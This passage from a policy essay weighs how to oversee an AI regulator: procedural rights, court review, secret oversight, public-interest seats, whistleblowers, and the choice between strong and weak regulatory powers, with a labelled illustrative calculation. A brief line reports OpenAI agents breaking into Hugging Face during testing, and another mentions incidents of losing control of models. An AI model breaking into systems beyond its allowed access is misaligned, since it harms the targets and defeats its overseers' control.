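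Companies also have rights before the Commission decides. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the protections of an older EU regulation on product checks. Under *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, explain how to challenge it, and give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides, unless the matter is urgent.

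The European Commission's 2026 regulation adds protections for companies facing a fine. A company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the case file. Usually only its outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted version, which keeps developers from learning each other's secrets. People whom a model might endanger have none of these rights.

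### American courts since 2024

Two US Supreme Court decisions in June 2024 strengthened companies' position against regulators. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its in-house tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment gives the accused a right to a jury. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

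After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "unacceptable risk" means in an AI statute, unless Congress had clearly left the definition to the regulator. They would still tend to respect the regulator's findings of fact, such as whether a model can guide someone through making a virus. Congress should therefore specify which technical questions the regulator should settle.

The Court limited the reach of *Jarkesy* on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies, including AT&T ($57 million), for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court voted eight to one to uphold the procedure because the penalties were not binding. *FCC v. AT&T* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a company can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue, in which case a jury decides the case without deferring to the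 FCC. Or it can pay and go to an appeals court, which has no jury and mostly accepts the FCC's findings of fact.

Congress could give Sunstein's proposed AI commission the same kind of penalty. But the Congressional Research Service points out that more companies may now refuse to pay, leaving agencies more dependent on the Justice Department, which may decline to sue. A president who can already dismiss the regulator would then have another way to drop a case. Congress could let the regulator's own lawyers sue, but the president could still dismiss the people who instruct them.

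It is less clear whether *Jarkesy* affects orders that don't involve money. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* reports that one lower court relied on it to cancel a Federal Trade Commission order against deceptive advertising. A developer could try the same argument against a stop order. The article argues that the Supreme Court is signalling a limit to such challenges, though its author's organisation filed a brief on the FCC's side. The Court has also agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which should clarify which disputes an agency may decide without a court.

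### Who reads the files?

Legislators can summon officials and cut budgets, but they can't follow every agency closely. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that Congress mostly relies on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from people an agency has affected, and does little routine monitoring of its own. A developer will complain at once about a rule it finds too strict, but people endangered by an overly lenient inspection usually don't know it. Legislators who rely on complaints will therefore hear less about lax regulation than about strict rules.

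Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, look for problems without waiting for complaints. They can read nearly all of an agency's records and they report to Congress, but they can't order anyone to change anything. They are also vulnerable to dismissal by the president. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law in firing the eight who sued, but she did not reinstate them.

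### Oversight in secret

An AI regulator's overseers will have to handle classified findings, so part of their work will be secret. Oversight of surveillance agencies is the longest-running example of such work.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of roughly 34,000 applications, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of cases over a three-month period.

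Suppose officials draft 100 applications. A strict court questions the officials, who then correct 25 applications and withdraw five, and the judge approves the remaining 95. A careless court approves all 100 as they are. Both courts approved every application they decided, so we can't tell them apart by their approval rates.

But a judge can't tell whether answers are true just by asking questions. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to spy on Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four after hearing only the government's side and without seeing the underlying files.

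Horowitz's staff then compared 25 other applications with the FBI's files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one. The Justice Department later told the court that very few of those errors were important. Even so, his staff had found in months problems that judges, who did not have the files, had missed for years.

In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants. The commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, approve nearly all the applications they receive. They work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who also employs inspectors to visit the agencies. The Commissioner's annual reports describe serious errors, including some that led police to search the wrong person's home.

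The system still missed a large failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence service. In 2019 MI5 admitted that it had kept intercepted material without the required safeguards. The Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful", and a tribunal found in 2023 that the failings went back to late 2014. Commissioners had approved warrants relying on MI5's assurances that it stored the material properly.

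An AI regulator's secret decisions therefore need a judge's approval beforehand and random checks of the files afterwards. Someone with a security clearance should also argue against the regulator's applications, as outside lawyers have sometimes done in the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court since a 2015 reform. The overseers could publish how often their questions changed an application and how many approved files later failed a check. The public would learn more from these figures than from the approval rate, and publishing them would not reveal any secrets.

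### Giving the public a seat

Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed the enforcement pyramid, also wanted an outsider present when a regulator and a company make deals. In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, they argue that officials and companies that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, but that the same closeness encourages capture. Rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion reduce capture but make cooperation harder.

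Their solution is to give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the company to court. An official could still be lenient with a company that deserved it. But if she dropped a strong case as a favour, the group could bring it using the same evidence.

Companies might then try to capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the seat, so that a group that became too friendly with the companies could lose it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they still underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence. That is a concern in AI policy, where a developer such as Anthropic helps fund an advocacy network. A law could deny the seat to groups that take money from developers, and require the chosen group's representatives to hold clearances and read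 dangerous findings on the regulator's premises.

The EU's Scientific Panel has some of these powers. The European Commission appointed its 60 independent experts, most of them academics, in June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets 20 members support a request for information from a developer, and lets 31 send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk. The Office normally has two weeks to respond, but the period starts only when it considers the submission complete.

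If the AI Office refuses to request the information, it must give the panel its reasons. But if it closes an alert without acting, the regulation doesn't require it to explain why or to tell the public. The panel can't sue. The Commission decides whether to renew members' two-year terms, which could discourage criticism. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models. It doesn't mention an alert, although the panel could have sent one privately.

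The Advisory Forum represents more interests but has less power. It gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states, asks for them (European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*). The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members. ECNL, a civil-rights group with a member on the forum, counts only 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). This count could understate the non-commercial side, because some universities may not be registered as non-profits.

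ECNL also complains that the Commission took nine months to choose the members, and so went without their advice on its guidelines for banned and high-risk systems. Uuk reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair from each side and heard an update on enforcement from the AI Office. Neither body comes close to the full proposal, because neither has a right to the regulator's files or the power to take up a case that the regulator has dropped.

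### When the regulator does nothing

A company can challenge a fine in court, but people who think a regulator has ignored a danger often have no decision to challenge. American judges presume that they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce a law, as the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). They can order an agency to act only if the law required that specific action (*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, 2004). A judge can therefore order a regulator to decide if the statute states that it "must decide within 30 days", but can't order it to investigate if the statute states only that it "may investigate".

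Even a successful case can take years. Environmental groups asked the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that its reasons had no basis in the statute.

European law lets people call on the Commission to act, and sue if it hasn't stated a position within two months. But the Commission can meet that deadline by refusing, and outsiders generally can't force it to pursue a company.

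Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must close them with a decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing it. These duties don't apply while the AI Office is still only asking questions.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises companies that build on another provider's model a reference number and an examination of their complaint, but sets no deadline for an answer. A firm that built a medical chatbot on another company's model could use this channel, but its patients could not. The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* for the general public excludes breaches of the model providers' duties.

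Britain has a better model in consumer law. Since 2002, approved consumer groups have been able to make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. The authority can decide to do nothing, but it must publicly justify that decision. An AI regulator could be required to respond in the same way to complaints from an expert panel or an approved rights group, leaving dangerous details out of the published response.

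### Whistleblowers and the press

Insiders often know about a failure long before official overseers do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them and the press 13%, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees named publicly, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

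Rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Fraud may also be easier for employees to notice in health care.

Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who learn through their work that a company is breaking the AI Act and report it. An AI Office official who saw her superiors drop a case under political pressure would have to rely on EU staff rules instead. These let her report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office, and later to bodies such as the European Ombudsman. They don't give her the same protection if she goes to a newspaper. That is reasonable if she leaks a file on making viruses, but much less so if she leaks a message telling her to leave a company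 alone.

### Does review make regulators slow or timid?

Companies with large legal budgets can use the courts to delay a penalty for years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over its dealings with computer makers, and courts were still ruling on the case in 2025. But part of that litigation corrected a real mistake, because the courts cancelled the original fine over flaws in the Commission's economic analysis.

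Regulators also cause delays themselves. Newspapers reported the misuse of phone customers' location data in 2018, but the FCC did not issue its penalties until 2024. The courts then took only two years to settle whether the procedure was constitutional.

A less visible problem is that officials may avoid decisions that a company could challenge in court. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found signs of this at the American car safety agency. After a court rejected part of its airbag rule in 1972, the agency gradually moved from writing safety rules to ordering recalls, which were easier to defend in court. Congress also turned against some of the agency's rules, so judges were not the only cause.

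Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined decades of American federal rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little sign that procedure and court review had seriously slowed agencies down. However, a count of published rules leaves out any that officials were afraid to propose. Court review probably does less harm overall than its critics claim, but an AI regulator is more vulnerable than most agencies because it faces a few very rich companies and has few staff to defend its decisions.

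The damage from delay depends largely on what happens during the case. In EU law, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so a dangerous model could stay off the market until the case is decided. The European Commission's regulation also pauses the five-year time limit for imposing a fine while a case is before the Court of Justice, so a company can't escape a fine by prolonging the litigation.

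### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause helped end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but such clauses can also remove safeguards. A 1978 American law let judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials. Congress let the law lapse in 1992 and revived it in 1994. By 1999, investigations under it had angered both parties, and Congress let it expire for good without voting to abolish it.

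A safeguard can lapse even when most legislators support it. Since 2015 an American law had protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down the government, and Congress did not restore it until mid-November.

Legislators should therefore put expiry dates only on intrusive powers, not on the right to a hearing, whistleblower protection or the overseers themselves. They can also write a fallback into the law for powers that protect the public. For example, if a legislature failed to renew an AI regulator's power to inspect models, the regulator could still inspect them with a judge's approval each time. A hostile legislature would then have to vote openly to end inspections, and companies would have less to gain from blocking the renewal.

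## When is a weaker regulator the safer choice?

Some critics would rather never grant a regulator strong powers than rely on overseers and expiry dates to control those powers. Each power that a legislature holds back limits abuse but also leaves some protection unenforced. For example, an official who can't refuse a licence can't use a refusal to punish a critic or to stop a reckless developer.

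### The case for weak powers

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a proposal to license frontier models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, just as nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. But the developer's staff would still have the full model, as would anyone who stole it or could afford to train their own, which cost about $100 million at the time. Howard thinks these groups could become more powerful than any state.

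Howard argues that if AI stops improving, licensing is unnecessary but does little damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the licensing board that decides who may build it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". People who want power would compete for seats on the board and for jobs at the licensed companies. Howard doubts that anyone could undo this arrangement later.

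In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. They argue that such policies make a society depend on a single safeguard. If someone steals the weights or training becomes cheap, that safeguard fails and the society is unprepared for the consequences.

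Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage no matter who has the technology. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would hinder a terrorist whether they used a licensed model, a stolen one or none at all.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

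Kapoor and Narayanan would demand more justification for a restriction if it is meant to prevent harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A presidential order halting a model's release could do all three. A statute requiring incident reports raises these concerns much less, and they support such reporting, along with whistleblower protection. So the best version of their argument supports a regulator that can demand information but can't decide who may build AI.

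### Where that case is vulnerable

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and a law that covered only finished products would not have covered that danger. The break-in contradicts Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. He based his remark that "We have time" on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, which looks far too low after three more years of rapid progress.

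He also assumes that power would be more widely spread without licensing. That was more plausible when training a leading model cost $100 million. When it costs a billion dollars or more, a few companies control the frontier with or without licensing.

Openness helps defenders most when they can repair a weakness quickly. A software company can release a patch within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should control the materials and equipment an attacker needs. That is good advice, but they admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to fund it.

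Their argument is also narrower than opponents of regulation sometimes suggest. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument doesn't cover laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### The case for strong powers

Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* reports that David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up Britain's AI safety institute, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Most researchers put the chance much lower, but the argument for strong powers doesn't need such high odds. A society can strengthen a weak regulator after an accident if it is still able to respond, but if a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody can learn from it and no court can compensate the victims.

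The other argument is that companies can still control people when the state withdraws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* points out that liberal countries already leave much surveillance to private companies, through workplace policies, credit scores and data brokers. Its sequel, *AI and Leviathan Part III*, predicts that AI will make slow governments break up or retreat to a few core tasks. Companies could then take over much of the rest. An American can sue the government for violating her freedom of speech, but the First Amendment generally doesn't bind the company that runs her chatbot.

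More advanced AI could make this imbalance worse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that if AI could replace most workers, the people who control it could gain enough economic power to undermine democracy. Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme version, in which such AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho compares the result to what colonialism did to indigenous societies, and calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very damaging.

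A weak regulator may also lead to more arbitrary use of power later. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may end up taking measures that are more burdensome and less effective. The export controls that American officials used against Anthropic in June 2026 are a small example, because they gave the company and the public few of the protections an AI statute could have included.

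### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a way to understand this disagreement in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They compare the power of the state with the power of society, meaning citizens' ability to organise and resist. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. They argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between the two, where state and society keep each other in check as both grow stronger.

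In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AI as capable as skilled people could push a country out of the corridor between a despotic state and one too weak to enforce its laws. A government could use AI to watch every camera continuously and punish every minor offence. In 2022, for instance, Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Police officers can ignore a harmless case, but the software made the habit visible to the regulator. Individuals and companies, meanwhile, could use AI to create false identities or hide money in structures too complicated for officials to follow.

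Both camps may therefore be right about different countries, or about the same country at different times. If a government already controls the courts and the press, giving it power over AI developers is dangerous. If officials can't even make a developer report a break-in, the greater danger is that they have too little power. Exactly where a country stands is hard to judge because there is no agreed measure of either kind of power. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score countries from 0 to 10 on each, which makes the judgements easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate.

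The corridor also gives legislators a reason to strengthen a regulator and its critics together. A law that lets officials inspect models could also give public-interest groups the right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for them. Weakening the regulator is a poor substitute. It may shift power from the state to a few AI companies, which are not the organised citizens Acemoglu and Robinson have in mind, and leave everyone else no better protected.

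A regulator's power can also grow without any change in the law. The right to demand a developer's logs gives it little power if ten officials have to read them, but much more if those officials have AI that can read every line. A modest power that legislators grant today may therefore be a strong one in five years.

### Ireland: large fines, reluctantly at first

Since 2018, EU data protection law has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads investigations into it. For Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Authorities in other countries can object to its draft decisions, and a board of all the national authorities can overrule it.

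*Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports on a May 2023 analysis by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. The analysis found that Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled 83% of cross-border complaints through "amicable resolution" instead of using its enforcement powers. Eight companies accounted for 87% of those complaints. The three-quarters figure in the headline is based on so few decisions that leaving out three cases raises it to 88%.

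An amicable settlement may suit someone who only wants a company to delete her photograph, but it doesn't help the millions of other users whose data the company handles in the same way.

A week after the report, the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The commission had proposed no fine, but the European board ordered it to impose one. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a total of €4.04 billion in fines issued by the commission by the end of 2025, and the Meta fine is almost 30% of that.

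The commission has since looked less timid. It issued €652 million in fines in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China and ordered the company to suspend them, according to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent*. It also fined an Irish government department €550,000 for its use of facial data. A partner at the law firm DLA Piper told the broadcaster RTÉ that the commission was "Europe's pre-eminent enforcer by some distance".

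That description fits the size of the fines better than their effect. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (February 2026) reported that the commission had collected only a fraction of the fines. Companies can delay payment while they appeal, so they may not pay a fine until years after it is imposed.

### The American consumer bureau since 2025

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to enforce consumer law against banks and other lenders. By its own count, it had obtained about $21 billion for consumers in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief by early 2025. In February 2025 its new acting head, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop almost all their work.

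In January 2025 the bureau had sued Capital One, accusing the bank of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. It dropped the case in February. In July it cancelled an order requiring Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, to refund about $80 million in overdraft fees. The bureau also tried to dismiss roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. A judge blocked the cuts, an appeals panel sided with the government in August, and in December the full court set that ruling aside to hear the case itself.

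Supporters of the retreat say the bureau had exceeded its authority, and that voters had elected a president who wanted less regulation. But Congress had not repealed the bureau's main enforcement powers. Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half in July 2025, however, which limits any future head who wants to use those powers again.

### Lacking a power and not using it

A regulator is powerless, rather than unwilling, if its officials would need a new law to act. Britain's AI Security Institute would need one to make a developer hand over a model. The consumer bureau already had the legal power to continue its case against Capital One, as the Irish commission did to fine Meta.

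More power doesn't make a regulator more willing to act. In both cases, it was more useful that another authority could act. The European board made the Irish commission fine Meta. After the consumer bureau dropped a case over fraud on the payment network Zelle, New York's attorney general sued the company that runs it.

We can't tell from either episode how much harm weak oversight causes, because nobody knows how Meta or Capital One would have behaved under a regulator that always used its powers. But the cases show that a strong statute can exist for years without providing strong protection, so comparing regulators requires considering what they will probably do as well as what the law allows.

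### An invented calculation

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI disaster that would do 100 units of harm to society. Without any regulator, the expected harm is 2 units a year. A strong regulator would prevent 60% of that harm and a weak one 20%. But somebody might abuse the regulator's powers, doing 30 units of harm each time. The yearly chance of that is 5% for the strong regulator and 1% for the weak one.

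| | Weak | Strong | Strong with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm prevented | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Expected benefit per year | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Yearly chance of abuse | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected cost of abuse per year | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Net benefit | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Without safeguards, the strong regulator prevents 0.8 units more harm than the weak one but adds 1.2 units of abuse, so the weak regulator is better. The strong one is even worse than no regulator. Safeguards such as court approval, second examiners and limits on what officials may keep slow the strong regulator down, so it prevents only 50% of the harm, but they cut the yearly chance of abuse to 2%. It then prevents 0.6 units more harm than the weak one and adds only 0.3 units of abuse, so it is the better choice.

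The result depends heavily on the assumed 2% yearly chance of disaster. Without safeguards, the strong regulator is better only if that chance is above 3%. With them, the threshold falls to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of AI risk often differ by factors of ten or more, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from. The chances of abuse are guesses too. A legislature therefore can't use the calculation to decide which regulator to create, but the calculation does show that safeguards can be worthwhile even if they make a regulator less effective.

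It also treats every loss as one that society can recover from. A 2% yearly chance of disaster becomes about 45% over 30 years. The safeguarded regulator would reduce that to about 26%, and the weak one only to about 38%. After a permanent disaster, society would no longer benefit from less abuse. But some abuse, such as a coup carried out with AI, could also be permanent. Because either choice may lead to irreversible harm, legislators can't settle the question by giving such harm infinite weight.

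The difference in abuse may also be smaller than in the table. A president who can punish a company through contracts or export controls might do so under either regulator. If the yearly chance of abuse were 4% with the weak regulator and 5% with the strong one, the strong one would add only 0.3 units of abuse and would be the better choice even without safeguards.

Unused powers have the opposite effect. If the strong regulator in the first comparison acted on only half the dangers it could deal with, it would prevent 30% of the harm, barely more than the weak one would, and the risk of abuse would still be 5%.

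A weaker regulator is the safer choice when a country could recover from the harms the regulator is meant to prevent, and its courts and legislature are too weak to make safeguards against abuse work. It is a poor choice when a model could help kill millions of people and judges can still overrule the government. The choice is hardest when the danger is grave and the courts are weak. A government in that position may be safe to trust only with powers to demand and publish information, although these could leave a catastrophic risk in place.

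### Could the courts do the work instead?

A weak regulator is easier to accept if something else can prevent the harm. Howard would make people liable for what they do with AI, and generally hold the makers of a model responsible only if they were negligent or contributed directly to the harm.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and that it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape being sued. All four considerations seem to apply to frontier AI. Developers understand their models better than officials do, but they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and a fraud victim may never learn which company's AI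 agent deceived him. Liability therefore suits ordinary injuries with a known cause much better than it suits the disasters that lead people to propose licensing.

The EU is making such claims easier. A new product liability directive, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. A victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, and a judge may presume that a defect caused the harm if proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, as a company, would have to rely on other laws.

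Liability can also discourage useful work, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines American medical implants in the early 1990s, when suppliers of the plastics used in some implants became much more exposed to lawsuits. Several suppliers withdrew from the market, and innovation in those implants then fell sharply. An AI developer resembles those suppliers because thousands of other companies build products on its models. If it had to pay for every failure of those products, it might refuse to serve hospitals.

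### Private lawsuits

Lawsuits have already put pressure on AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge let most of her case proceed in May 2025. That autumn the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. Legislators and the Federal Trade Commission were also pressing such companies by then, so we can't attribute the restriction to the lawsuit alone. The settlement meant that no jury would hear evidence that might have helped other parents and regulators understand what went wrong.

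The Capital One case is a more direct test of whether private plaintiffs can replace an agency. Savers had been suing the bank since 2023 and continued after the consumer bureau dropped its own case. They agreed to settle for $425 million, about a fifth of what the bureau had said customers lost. New York's attorney general and others objected, and a judge rejected the deal in November 2025. A revised version in January 2026 added higher interest rates for existing savers. The private lawsuits recovered some of the money the bureau had stopped pursuing, but the savers needed a public official's help to get better terms.

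Many customers of American companies can't sue together because their contracts send disputes to private arbitration and forbid group claims, and few will hire a lawyer over a $50 loss. Private lawsuits can also be used to harm opponents, so moving power from officials to private plaintiffs reduces abuse by officials but leaves more room for abuse by plaintiffs and their backers. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, secretly financed a privacy case that bankrupted the news publisher Gawker in 2016, years after one of its sites had written about his sexuality.

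### Disclosure and insurance

Disclosure laws restrict companies less than licensing does. Howard would require organisations to reveal when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, recommends more transparency because the amount of computing used in training may become a worse guide to a model's abilities. Caputo also argues that transparency would burden companies less and protect fundamental rights.

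The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is mixed. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in 2019 that an earlier salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison, and that the grades had no clear effect on illness. Diners could also understand a letter grade easily, whereas few chatbot users will read a 200-page safety report. And the grades came from public inspectors, while a country with a weak AI regulator might have no equivalent inspectors for AI.

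The R Street Institute trusts insurers and rating bodies more than officials, because a private overseer that misjudges risk loses money and customers. It also argues that public regulation crowds out such overseers before they can grow. The credit-rating agencies' record before 2008 is a reason to doubt the first claim. As for the second, several large American insurers asked state regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers that won't cover a risk won't inspect it either, so a government that wanted them to do a regulator's work would probably have to require developers to buy insurance and find someone to enforce that rule.
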